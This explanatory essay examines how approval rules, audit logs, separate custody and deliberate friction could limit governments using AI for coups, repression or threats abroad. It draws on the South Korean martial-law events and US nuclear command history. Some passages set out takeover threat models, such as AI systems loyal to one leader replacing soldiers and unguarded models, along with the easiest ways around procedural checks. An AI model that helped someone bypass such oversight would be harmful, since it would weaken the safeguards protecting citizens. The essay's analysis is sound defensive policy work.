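# Internal Procedures as Safeguards Against Military Misuse of Government AI

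## What are internal usage processes, and what are they meant to prevent?

An internal usage process is a written government procedure that sets out who may use an AI system, for what purpose, with whose approval, and what records must be kept. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and police have begun to use general-purpose AI models like those companies sell to the public. A government can try to limit what its officials do with these models through criminal law, or by buying models that refuse certain requests. An internal usage process regulates use itself, much as a hospital pharmacy controls who may open the opioid cupboard.

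Suppose a defence ministry official wants forty opposition politicians in custody by morning, and the ministry has an AI planning system with access to its databases. With no procedure in place, the official could log in, ask for a plan and get the politicians' home addresses, their likely whereabouts that night, the nearest reliable units, and an order of arrests that keeps one target from warning the next. The official wouldn't have to tell anyone else, and if the system keeps no history, nobody could find out later.

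Under an internal usage procedure, the official's account covers logistics but does not open the files on citizens. To open them, the official has to state a purpose in writing and get the agreement of two approvers (people whose consent the procedure requires), such as a lawyer and a second officer. The system copies the request into an audit log, a record of who used it, when and for what, which an inspector outside the ministry can read. These steps don't make the arrests impossible. The official can lie about the purpose, pressure the lawyer, find a more compliant one, or order a technician to switch the checks off. But each of these takes time, and most involve another person who might reveal what the official is doing.

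Friction means the time, effort, cooperation and exposure that a procedure adds. Coercive use means using AI to force, threaten, watch or punish people or states. Much of it is lawful, since armies threaten and police arrest as part of their ordinary work. Coercive use is misuse when it is unlawful or helps someone seize or entrench power.

### Three kinds of misuse, two lines of research

The idea draws on two pieces of research that started from different questions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote one of them, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They asked how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy, and what would prevent it. Seizing power is the main misuse they consider. In one of their scenarios, a president restricts the best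 hacking tools to a small circle, breaks into the army's own robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law and disband the legislature.

Repressing the population is a different kind of misuse that does not require such a rupture. Forethought points out that governments lack the staff to fully use many of their legal powers. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, enforcing laws selectively against opponents and extending surveillance through steps that might each look like ordinary administration.

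The remaining kind of misuse is directed at other countries. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest, researchers at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". They worry that a rival that expects trampling might start a war to prevent it. They are not certain that AI will give anyone such dominance, but a government that fears it may still act.

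The difference affects what a procedure can achieve. Someone plotting a coup is usually hiding from most of the state, so a rule that requires a second person's involvement makes the plot harder. Abusing another country could be the considered policy of a whole government, and requiring approval does not prevent it if every approver is in favour. A foreign rival is reassured only by rules it can see and believe, which is a separate problem from whether the rules work.

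Both lines of research also use the AI industry's term "model specification", or "model spec", for a document that states how an AI model should behave, including what it should refuse. The developer then trains the model to follow the document, with imperfect results. A guardrail-free model is a version without the training or filters that make it refuse harmful requests. Staff at AI companies already work with something similar, the "helpful-only" models that Forethought describes as having few safeguards. If a ministry has a guardrail-free model, the model won't refuse to help an official with the arrest plan, so the only remaining safeguard is the rule about who may use it. Patell and Guest, the source of the phrase "internal usage processes", therefore want rules on who can access such models, though they expect the resulting friction to be only a minor obstacle to a government that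 breaks its word.

### What form a procedure takes

A legislature can write a procedure into law, or an administrator can set one in software. The list below ranks the forms used in the United States, roughly from hardest to easiest to remove.

| Form | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress | Votes in both chambers, then the president's signature or an override of the veto |
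| Presidential memorandum | The president | A new memorandum, which may be secret |
| Department directive | The head of the department | A reissued or cancelled directive |
| Local policy | A commander or office head | An order to the unit or office |
| Software setting | An administrator | A few minutes at a keyboard |

Safeguards that are easier to adopt also tend to be easier to remove. Forethought notes that laws are hard to establish and hard to remove, while a company's internal policies are easier to establish and remove. The American policy on autonomous weapons is a Defense Department directive, in the middle of the table, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* objects that the department could rescind it at any point. Everything below the statute is also under a single chain of command headed by the president. Contract terms fall outside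 the ranking because a government cannot rewrite its supplier's terms on its own.

The ranking measures how hard a rule is to repeal, not how well it prevents misuse at a given moment. A software setting can block a request that a statute can only forbid, but someone with the right account can change the setting. That is a reason to want both, with the law requiring the setting and naming who may alter it.

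### Why the question arises now

This question was hypothetical until recently. The Pentagon has now made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, as Patell and Guest recount. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly used in the American raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela, and it assisted with targeting during the fighting with Iran, according to Forethought. Outside checks on such uses are limited. Much of the work is secret, legislatures often lack the access and skill to inspect it, and government contracts often require the supplier to retain no data, so the company cannot see what its customer is doing either.

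Abusive orders have also faced an older check that nobody had to design. They have needed many people to carry them out, and some of those people refuse or delay. People who worry about AI in government often cite South Korea as a recent example, though the case is more complicated than brief accounts suggest.

### Seoul, December 2024

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared emergency martial law. The decree banned all political activity, and troops went to the National Assembly, the country's parliament, and to the election commission. The constitution lets parliament demand an end to martial law by a vote, but enough lawmakers had to get into the chamber before soldiers stopped them. At about 01:02, the 190 who had made it in voted unanimously to lift the decree, and Yoon gave way about three hours later (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026, *South Korea punishes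 former president who thought he could unravel democracy*).

Yoon later called the decree a mere warning. The court that tried him for insurrection rejected this claim. It believed the senior officers who testified that Yoon had told them to break down the doors, firing if necessary, and drag out the people inside, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon’s martial law claim* (2026). In February 2026 the court sentenced Yoon to life in prison.

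An ordinary approval rule was part of the reason the plan failed. Helicopters carrying special forces needed clearance to enter the airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, whose approval they needed, refused three times because the crews did not clearly explain the purpose of the flight. In *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (2025), the legal scholar Yoomin Won attributes a 40-minute delay to these refusals. The radio transcript obtained by Kang and Kim (2026), in *On the day martial law was declared*, shows that the helicopters were held in the air for 12 minutes, from 22:59 to 23:11. Counting from the first refusal at 22:46 gives 25 minutes. Whichever figure is right, the helicopters reached parliament at 23:40 by Won's account, 82 minutes before the vote, so the delay alone cannot explain why the plan failed.

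Reluctance among those given the orders seems to explain much of the rest. In The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026), a parliamentary security officer who pulled two of the soldiers to the floor recalls that the highly trained men kept pushing forward but were clearly not using their full force. Won writes that the legal director of the military's counterintelligence command and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. Soldiers went anyway but then stalled, eating instant noodles at a convenience store while parliament voted, according to The Korea Times (2024), which quotes a lawmaker who credited this passive resistance with saving the servers. Crowds and parliamentary staff also obstructed the soldiers, and the operation was so hasty that one helicopter crew forgot its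 flight log.

The best-known refusal now looks less clear-cut. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command became famous, and received a medal, for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge towards parliament. Hankyoreh 21's *조성현 대령의 그날, ‘공’과 ‘과’ 무엇이 앞서는가* (2026) draws on testimony to reconstruct the sequence. At about 00:42, Cho's superior ordered him to send men into the main building and pull the lawmakers out. Cho said he understood, then called back about a minute later to ask for the order to be reconsidered. He testified that he never passed it to the 15 soldiers already inside the grounds. But he had sent those soldiers there, and he did pass on a milder version, to clear a path for the special forces when they brought lawmakers out. He gave the order to wait at the bridge at about 01:20, after parliament had voted.

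One special counsel looked at this record and declined to charge Cho, reasoning that he had helped end martial law early. A second indicted him in August 2026, along with Hong Jang-won, a deputy head of the intelligence service whom many Koreans also credited with resisting (최, 2026, *홍장원·조성현도 내란 가담"…종합특검, 58명 기소*). The national police chief's case is similar. Won praises him for not arresting lawmakers, but he had sent police to parliament, and the Constitutional Court ruled that he could not stay in office after carrying out orders he knew to be unlawful, according to Newsday.

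Others obeyed. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that a Seoul court gave five former commanders between nine and 18 years for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. One written procedure also failed outright. According to testimony described in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘내란 가담 의혹’ 김명수 향하는 부하들 진술*, a senior officer on the Joint Chiefs of Staff checked the martial-law handbook and told the chairman that the declaration had skipped a required recommendation from the Joint Chiefs, but the chairman dismissed this as a rule for wartime. The chairman says he does not remember the advice. The airspace rule had kept the helicopters circling until somebody cleared them, but skipping the recommendation did not delay the plotters because no later step depended on it.

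Only a few officers refused orders outright that night, so Forethought's summary that "commanders refused orders" is too simple. More of them delayed, asked questions, did half of what they were told or changed course once the outcome was clear. That still helped, because the plan depended on speed and on many people doing their part.

### What changes when software does the work

The officers in Seoul had leverage because Yoon needed them. More generally, Forethought argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. If AI systems loyal to one person replace those people, the leader no longer has to persuade them. Even partial replacement could be enough, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters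 could keep other forces from intervening.

The strong form of this argument requires machines that can replace infantry, and Davidson and colleagues said in April 2025 that the risks they described depended on AI far more capable than what existed then. Desk work, such as locating people, requires much less capable AI. Yoon's side gave the police chief a list of politicians, journalists and judges to locate, and according to Won, he did not cooperate. An AI system with access to phone and camera records could give such locations to anyone whose account permits the query, without the police chief's cooperation.

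AI systems can also refuse orders, and Forethought expects real pressure to build systems that follow the law and not just the leader. But it worries that this pressure may weaken. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience, a crisis shortens testing, and in a constitutional dispute the parties may disagree about what the law is. According to Forethought, the military AI systems of 2025 were designed to follow instructions, with the human operator responsible for legality. If the operator is removed and the design stays the same, nobody has that responsibility.

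Sceptics could also cite Seoul as evidence that people are a poor safeguard, since the troops did go and several of the supposed resisters now face charges. This makes the human check that automation would remove less valuable, but perhaps not by much. Even if most people obeyed, a few slow or uncooperative ones in the right places could disrupt the timing. Copies of one AI model, all with the same instructions, would not include these exceptions.

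Forethought observes that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they produce written reasoning and records as they work. After the events in Seoul, prosecutors spent more than a year reconstructing who had said what to whom, and two special counsels still disagreed about one man's phone calls. A complete log would have settled much of this, provided that someone outside the chain of command had kept it.

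Colonel Kim could delay the helicopters because a rule already required his clearance, and he used that requirement to ask what the flight was for. No one asks the purpose of a query to an AI system unless the procedure requires it and gives someone the authority to refuse.

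## How can a procedure slow or stop an abusive order?

The airspace rule in Seoul gave a veto to someone outside the plot, delayed the plotters, and left a radio transcript. These effects can occur separately. An official might win over every approver and still leave a record, or erase the record and still be delayed by a month. The example below returns to the ministry official who wants forty politicians in custody by morning. All the probabilities are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

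### Getting other people to agree

Suppose an official needs the consent of four approvers, and each independently refuses an abusive order with probability 0.2. The order goes ahead only if all four agree, which happens with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The approvers therefore stop the order about 59% of the time, even though each would agree to it 80% of the time. Armed forces apply the smallest version of this idea, the two-person rule, to nuclear weapons so that no one can act alone.

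This result depends heavily on the approvers' independence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the leader has picked all four for loyalty, in which case none of them refuses. The order then passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 70%. Adding approvers helps only to a limited extent. Ten approvers whom the leader had not picked would let through only 11% of abusive orders, but if there were still a 50% chance that the leader had picked them all for loyalty, the overall figure would be about 55%. No number of approvers can bring it below 50%. Whoever designs the procedure should therefore consider who appoints the approvers before considering how many there are.

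The rule's wording also matters. If it requires the consent of "a ministry lawyer" and the ministry has four, the official can ask each in turn until one signs. The order then fails only if all four refuse, which happens about once in 600 attempts. If the rule instead requires all four to consent, the same four people stop 59% of abusive orders.

One way to find approvers who think differently is to draw them from different organisations. Katyal (*Internal Separation of Powers*, 2006) argues that American agencies with different missions should deliberately overlap, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, have to convince each other before a question reaches the president. Katyal observes that Colin Powell acted differently as secretary of state than he had as head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Approvers from separate departments are less likely to all give in to an abusive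 order, although in the United States they all still work for the president.

### Time for others to find out

If a secret plan has a 3% chance of leaking on any given day, a 30-day wait gives it about a 60% chance of being exposed (1 − 0.97³⁰), while a three-day wait gives it about 9%. The daily chance would presumably rise with each additional approver, so approval requirements and waiting periods reinforce each other.

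Exposure helps only if someone can still act on it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, extended their 1987 theory of this problem. They were writing about American regulators, such as the agency that controls air pollution. Congress and the president give an agency a job, and the agency may then do something else. Punishing it afterwards often fails, even when everybody can see what it did, because a new law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. If the agency's policy lies anywhere among the positions that these three prefer, going back to the original bargain would leave at least one of them worse off, and that one can block the correction, even though all three would have agreed to forbid the policy in advance.

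Their answer is procedure. Under the most formal process, an American agency has to announce that it is considering a rule, take comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination and produce a record of the evidence for its choice. These steps force it to move slowly and in public, so affected groups can raise what McCubbins and colleagues call a fire alarm, and politicians can step in while the old policy still stands. The argument is stronger for a coup, because a regulator's fait accompli only wins over some of the people who could reverse it, while the ministry official's plan would imprison them.

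The publicity is harder to reproduce in military programmes. Katyal notes that the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind much of this process, exempts military and foreign affairs functions. The public learns nothing from a month's delay inside a secret programme, so someone with a security clearance and a duty to investigate, such as an inspector or a legislative committee, has to take the place of the affected groups.

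Evidence from ordinary regulation also supports the theory less than its fame would suggest. Potter's *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay* analysed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus and found that agencies slow down significantly when the president, Congress or the courts are more inclined to disagree with them, in order to wait for a more favourable political climate. Woods surveyed state administrators and found that mandatory analyses of costs and risks were associated with less perceived influence for elected politicians, whereas the theory predicts more. Administrators' perceptions are weak evidence of actual influence, but Potter's finding is harder to dismiss. It means that an official who controls the timing of a procedure can use it against the overseers, for instance by filing a request when the legislature is out of session.

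### Records, keys and silence

A log entry with a name on it can become evidence in court. The ministry official has to state a purpose before opening the files, and stating the true one would be close to confessing. A false purpose, such as "fuel logistics", would be recorded beside the forty home addresses that contradict it. This won't worry a leader who expects to win and then control the archive, but it should worry the technician and the second officer, who don't know who will win and have less to gain. The Seoul court's sentencing of five former commanders gives such people reason to take the risk seriously.

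Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists fear of later prosecution among the reasons human subordinates sometimes resist a president, and notes that AI agents would not have this fear by default. They would not leak to the press either. A log that ties every consequential action of an AI agent to a named human restores some of that fear, because that person can go to prison.

Approvers and logs are weaker safeguards when the official may already have the tool. Separate custody places a dangerous tool with people other than those who would use it. *Desirable Inefficiency* (Ohm and Frankle, 2018) describes how the stock exchange IEX sends all its trading traffic through 38 miles of fibre-optic cable, coiled in a box about the size of a shoebox. The detour adds a delay of 350 microseconds, which removes some of the advantage of ultra-fast traders. Software could have produced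 the same delay more cheaply, but someone could have removed it with a few keystrokes. An inspector can check the cable in a few hours by tracing where it goes. Ohm and Frankle then imagine the financial regulator keeping such boxes in its own machine room, where an exchange could not secretly plug in a shortcut.

In the ministry, the equivalent would be for a different agency to hold the key to the citizen files and release it for one approved query at a time. An official can ignore a refusal from an approver inside the ministry, but cannot open the files if the other agency withholds the key.

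The default when nobody answers also matters. A procedure can let a request go ahead unless someone objects within a day, or it can block the request until someone signs. McCubbins and colleagues describe the same choice in American product regulation, where a company had to prove a drug safe before selling it but could sell a chemical until somebody proved it dangerous. In Seoul, stalling was more common than open refusal, which suggests why the choice matters for coercion. If silence counts as approval, the soldiers eating noodles in the convenience store have consented to the operation. Requiring a signature lets them stop it without needing the courage to refuse openly, because whoever wants it to proceed must find someone willing to sign.

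Officials can come to sign out of habit, though. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, warns that approving an AI system's polished recommendation takes much less effort than reconstructing the facts behind it, so people end up ratifying recommendations instead of judging them. For high-stakes approvals, Niu proposes "auditable friction", a forced pause during which the approver must ask for more evidence, inspect where the evidence came from or write down reasons before the system proceeds. An official could still enter boilerplate, but boilerplate reasons for requesting forty politicians' addresses would look bad later.

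### Small obstacles

Some delays can hinder abuse even if nobody refuses an order. An iPhone allows four wrong passcodes without penalty, then imposes a one-minute wait after the fifth, rising to an hour by the ninth. These waits barely affect an owner who mistypes, but they stop a thief from trying every combination. Ohm and Frankle describe such delays as filters that separate people by how much they want something.

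In a police database, the filter would stop an officer who might look up a former partner if it took ten seconds but won't invent a case number and sign it. It might also stop more serious abuses early. Forethought suggests that leaders may contemplate seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity could prevent the intention from forming. This is plausible but hard to test, because plots that never start leave no evidence. A leader who has already decided on a coup will fill in the form, so the procedure then has to rely on the approvers and whoever holds the key.

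### The cheapest way round

A procedure can hinder an official no more than the easiest way around it does. An official who can reach the same result by several routes will take the easiest one, however difficult the others are.

In the earlier example, an official who needs four independent approvers has a 41% chance of success after a 30-day wait. Suppose an administrator can switch the check off in an afternoon, and also refuses with probability 0.2. An official who goes to the administrator instead succeeds 80% of the time, on the same day, with almost no time for a leak. Adding more approvers or a longer form would not change this. The next improvement has to limit the administrator's powers, for example by requiring a second administrator in another agency to agree. After that, the ministry has to address whichever route has become the easiest. Some of these routes lie outside the ministry,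 such as a contractor's system or a commercial AI model on a private account.

Real governments have taken such routes. Katyal recounts that in 2001 White House officials planning military commissions to try terrorism suspects skipped the usual debate between agencies and kept the final details from the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, and from Powell, the secretary of state. The overlapping departments that Katyal recommends already existed, but the planners didn't consult them. Niu describes a much older case. After a great rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors of Tang China found their civil service thorough but too slow for military orders, so they sent the orders through palace eunuchs. The eunuchs gradually acquired the power to decide which reports reached the emperor first. A slow official channel can therefore push business into a faster one that nobody has thought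 to supervise.

A procedure can deter an abusive order even if a leader has the power to override it. *Internal Separation of Powers* leaves the president a formal power to override internal checks, but Katyal expects the checks to deter abuse anyway, because reporting requirements would bring the override to the attention of Congress. Howell (2006), in *Political Checks on a Politicized Presidency*, replied that this was far too hopeful, since presidents fill agencies with like-minded people and move important decisions into the White House. He called internal checks "likely fifth-best options", behind Congress, the courts, the public and even international organisations. Katyal's deterrent also depends on somebody outside the executive hearing about the override and caring, so the two agree more than their exchange suggests. A president who overrides a check in secret faces few consequences.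 A leader who can replace the approvers can also get around the procedure easily.

### What it used to cost to follow someone

All of this assumes that cost restrains governments. The best figures on this come from surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police had attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for 28 days. All nine justices of the US Supreme Court held that this was a search under the Constitution. Justice Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following someone for a month took a large team, so the police rarely did it.

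*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) supplies the figures that Alito did not give. It puts an FBI agent's time at $50 an hour, including benefits. Following a car covertly through a city takes about five agents in five cars, so that one of them is in position whichever way the target turns. A radio beeper on the target's car cuts this to two agents in one vehicle. With a satellite (GPS) tracker, no agents need to follow the car, and the remaining costs are four hours of labour to fit and remove the tracker and a service fee of about $40 a month. Tracking a phone through the network doesn't require physical access to the car.

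| Method | Cost per hour | Cost for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars, covert | $275 | $184,800 |
| Radio beeper, one car | $105–113 | about $70,800 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36–10 | $240 |
| Phone, through the network operator | $0.04–5.21 | $30–2,800 |

The hourly ranges reflect the length of the operation and, for phones, the operator's prices. Over 28 days, the five cars cost about 770 times as much as the GPS tracker. Bankston and Soltani propose a rule of thumb based on these figures. When a new technique cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less, courts should treat its use as a search and make the police meet legal requirements. They admit that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule draws on the legal scholar Harry Surden's argument that physical difficulty gives people a kind of unwritten right, and that when technology removes the difficulty, lawmakers can replace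 it with legal restrictions.

The calculation leaves out equipment and uses prices from roughly 2009 to 2013. It also leaves out the cost of reviewing the collected data, which AI now lowers. And it measures only prices, so it does not show that police followed more people when prices fell. A radio report that Bankston and Soltani cite comes closer to showing that law can restore a cost. According to the report, FBI teams of six to eight agents replaced GPS trackers in many cases after the *Jones* ruling.

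Paperwork alone cannot make tracking as expensive as it used to be. If each request to track a phone took three hours of staff time at the same $50 an hour, a month of the cheapest phone tracking would rise from $30 to $180, still about a thousandth of the cost of the five cars. The extra work would take 120 hours for the ministry's forty politicians, or a few days for a small office. For 100,000 citizens it would take 300,000 hours, more than a hundred agents working for a year. Requiring a separate approval for each target therefore seriously hinders mass surveillance, provided that nobody can approve targets in bulk. It does little to protect a few important people from persecution unless an approver looks at the names and refuses.

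### When friction protects the wrong thing

Procedures also slow lawful acts. An essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, criticizes reform proposals that add so many procedures that agencies "either struggle to act or give up before they start". McCubbins and colleagues think delay is useful but concede that it has drawbacks for everyone. In an army, people could die if a crew under missile attack has to wait for a lawyer. Katyal accepts that disasters and sudden invasions require fast decisions, and would have other agencies review those decisions afterwards.

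Friction can also protect a bad practice that is already in place. If a security service has kept an unlawful watchlist for years and every change to the system needs four signatures, an official who wants to delete the list must collect all four. One reluctant approver can therefore keep the abuse going. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of reform falls as the number of approvers rises.

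The usual reply is that where friction is added matters more than how much is added. Ohm and Frankle illustrate this with a thought experiment called "a server on Mars". Suppose the law required every facial-recognition service to wait four minutes before naming a face, roughly the time a radio signal takes to reach Mars when the planet is close to Earth. A stalker could no longer identify a stranger walking past, while someone sorting holiday photographs would barely notice. The delay would almost entirely affect the use that the law is meant to discourage. They describe it as a dial that a regulator can turn, rather than a switch between permitted and forbidden.

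In the ministry, this would mean requiring the approvers to sign off on searches of citizens' files but not on logistics queries, with the strictest requirements for searches that name politicians, judges or journalists. One person should be able to stop an operation, narrow it or delete a target alone, because the procedure is meant to slow only coercion. During a missile attack, one officer could act at once, but the log entry would go straight to an outside inspector and the permission would lapse after a few hours.

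Someone still has to decide in advance which orders qualify for the faster emergency route, and a plotter will try to make his orders qualify. South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol, for example, called his decree emergency martial law. If declaring an emergency gives access to every file in the ministry, a plotter can use it to bypass all the approvers on the ordinary route. An emergency rule for air defence should therefore give an officer access to the missile batteries but not to any files that contain politicians' home addresses.

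## What do nuclear weapons controls show?

For eighty years the United States has been building procedures that let the president order the use of nuclear weapons and prevent anyone else from doing so. Peter Feaver, a political scientist and former National Security Council official, calls the main difficulty the always/never dilemma. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, because an enemy who expects to disable them has a reason to strike first. They must never go off by accident or on anyone else's orders. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told the Senate that measures that serve one aim can harm the other. For example, letting field commanders fire without permission allows them to retaliate if an enemy kills the president first, but it also lets a confused officer start a nuclear war.

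American presidents have sometimes accepted that risk. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower, who had poor communications and almost no early warning, gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if they came under major attack and could not reach him. Standing orders in force from 1957 to 1968 called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025), a history of launch authority, describes how later presidents withdrew these permissions as communications and warning improved. The last formal one seems to have ended in 1992.

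### Civilian custody

At first nobody had settled who could order an atomic bombing. President Truman approved using the bomb on Japan in broad terms, but the secretary of war and the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, authorized the order. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall learned that a third bomb would soon be ready. He wrote by hand that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President". Knight-Boyle traces the present requirement for presidential authorization to that note.

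A year later, Congress took the bombs from the army and gave them to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Only the president could order the commission to hand them over. Custody mattered because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Truman refused to give the military custody, saying he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one.

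According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), the officers argued that weapons had to be at hand in an emergency and that men who had never assembled or repaired a bomb could not rely on it in battle. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain. His argument helped the civilians for a while, but it no longer held once soldiers were better trained and the weapons were simpler.

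Separate custody also caused little delay in those years. The arsenal held nine bombs in 1946, and the air force's Strategic Air Command expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it planned to do so in two hours. A one-day handover adds little to a 45-day mobilisation but is too slow for a two-hour one. The Defense Department gained custody of the weapons at the armed forces' storage sites in 1959, and of the rest in 1966–67.

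Separate custody survived on a smaller scale. In January 1969 the National Guard, whose units belong to the states, manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Some had nuclear-tipped Nike Hercules missiles, but guardsmen were not Defense Department employees and could not legally hold the warheads. Each nuclear site therefore had a separate federal detachment that controlled access to the plug that armed the warheads. Air defence allows only minutes to respond, so separate custody can be fast if both parties work at the same site.

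India has separated custody from use more fully. By most outside accounts, its civilian nuclear scientists and defence researchers long held the warhead components while the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft, so nobody could launch a nuclear weapon until several organisations brought the parts together. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first, which makes the delay easier to accept. But a submarine on patrol has to carry its warheads, and India's newer missiles come in sealed canisters suited to warheads that are already fitted. In both countries, separate custody weakened as the armed forces sought to respond faster.

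### Coded locks

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with the forces of its NATO allies. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* explains that a 1954 law required the Defense Department to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully and currently informed, although the department chose to report only "significant" matters. Committee members and their advisers toured the European bases and found allied pilots sitting in aircraft loaded with working American bombs. The only sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. In an often-repeated account, the physicist Harold Agnew asked one sentry what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

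President Kennedy stopped sending weapons to the allies until his officials had plans to fit locks, according to the National Security Archive. In June 1962 he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, American as well as allied. The device, which became known as a permissive action link, blocks a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) includes advice from Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

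- stop a single psychotic individual
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control
- prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat
- keep a weapon useless after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it

Wiesner thought the available hardware would probably stop a lone individual and would deter the troops. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because that would require the weapon to destroy itself when someone tampered with it. Fitting the hardware to every weapon covered by the order would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

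The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could improve both safety and readiness, and they cared more about readiness. The engineers had first called the device a "prescribed" action link but changed the name to "permissive", partly because it sounded less restrictive. Officers became more willing to accept the locks once they saw that the locks would let them scatter weapons widely in a crisis, to protect them from attack, without losing control of them. But in 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many of the smaller weapons still had no locks. Later designs came closer to Wiesner's fourth aim, because entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock disables the weapon until the factory rebuilds it.

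Wiesner also noted that any level of command could hold the code. If the officer guarding the weapon had it, he wrote, control would return to what it had been before the lock was added.

### Eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the secret code that unlocked the Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, had for years been 00000000, because the air force worried more about a slow launch than an unauthorised one. Asked about this by a congressional committee, the military replied that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

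Blair (2015) answered with air force documents. A 1973 manual instructs crews to keep the eight code dials on the launch panel at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual is the first in the series to mention an unlock code. According to Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, the command made the change because it wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty, which was safe only if the crew no longer had the enabling code. From then on, the code arrived with the launch order.

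According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty all along. This broke the two-person rule, which required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they came near the weapons or the controls. He writes that the air force knew and did nothing, and that it installed a real lock only when it wanted to officially allow crews to sleep on duty.

The air force's denial might be literally true if eight zeros on a dial don't count as a code. But its own history supports Blair on the substance, because it says the change removed an "independent launch capability" from the crews' control centres. His charge that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's order is weaker. The order covered weapons in NATO commands, and officials were still putting off a decision on locks for the Minuteman a year later, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). In *The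 secret code is 00000000*, Bellovin (2004) also objects that Blair confused permissive action links with other systems for controlling use. The distinction matters for the history of the device, but neither kind of code restrains a crew that already has it. Submarine crews had the technical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997.

### Choosing and watching the people

The two-person rule depends on the second person being willing to object, so the armed forces also try to choose reliable people. Under the Defense Department's personnel reliability programme, commanders certify everyone who works with nuclear weapons. They then watch for drug use, heavy drinking, mental illness and other signs of trouble, and can suspend a person's access.

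This screening can miss a great deal. According to NTI's *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, an air force investigation in 2014 found 11 missile officers guilty of using cocaine and ecstasy. Investigators also happened to discover that 34 officers had been cheating in their monthly certification exams, and 92 officers eventually lost their certification. The Arms Control Association reported that all the exam-cheating cases known that January had occurred at one base in Montana. Two officers who have covered for each other in exams are poor guards against each other, and certifying them separately does not reveal that they have done so.

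A personnel reliability programme can also end up selecting for obedience. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, a trainee missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force removed him from the course and later discharged him. A programme run this way catches unstable officers, but it may also remove those most likely to question an abusive order.

Careful selection did not prevent a serious failure of custody at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. On 29 August 2007, airmen there loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles due for retirement, six of which still carried nuclear warheads. The aircraft stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana, and waited there for hours until a ground crew noticed the warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody in charge knew where they were. Several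 teams should have checked the missiles, but none did so properly. Investigators found that airmen had replaced the formal scheduling process with their own informal one.

Feaver calls this pattern the "paradox of control". The more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason subordinates have to find workarounds that the commanders don't know about or don't fully understand. He considers rules more important than technology, and the people who apply the rules more important than either.

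### From the president to the crew

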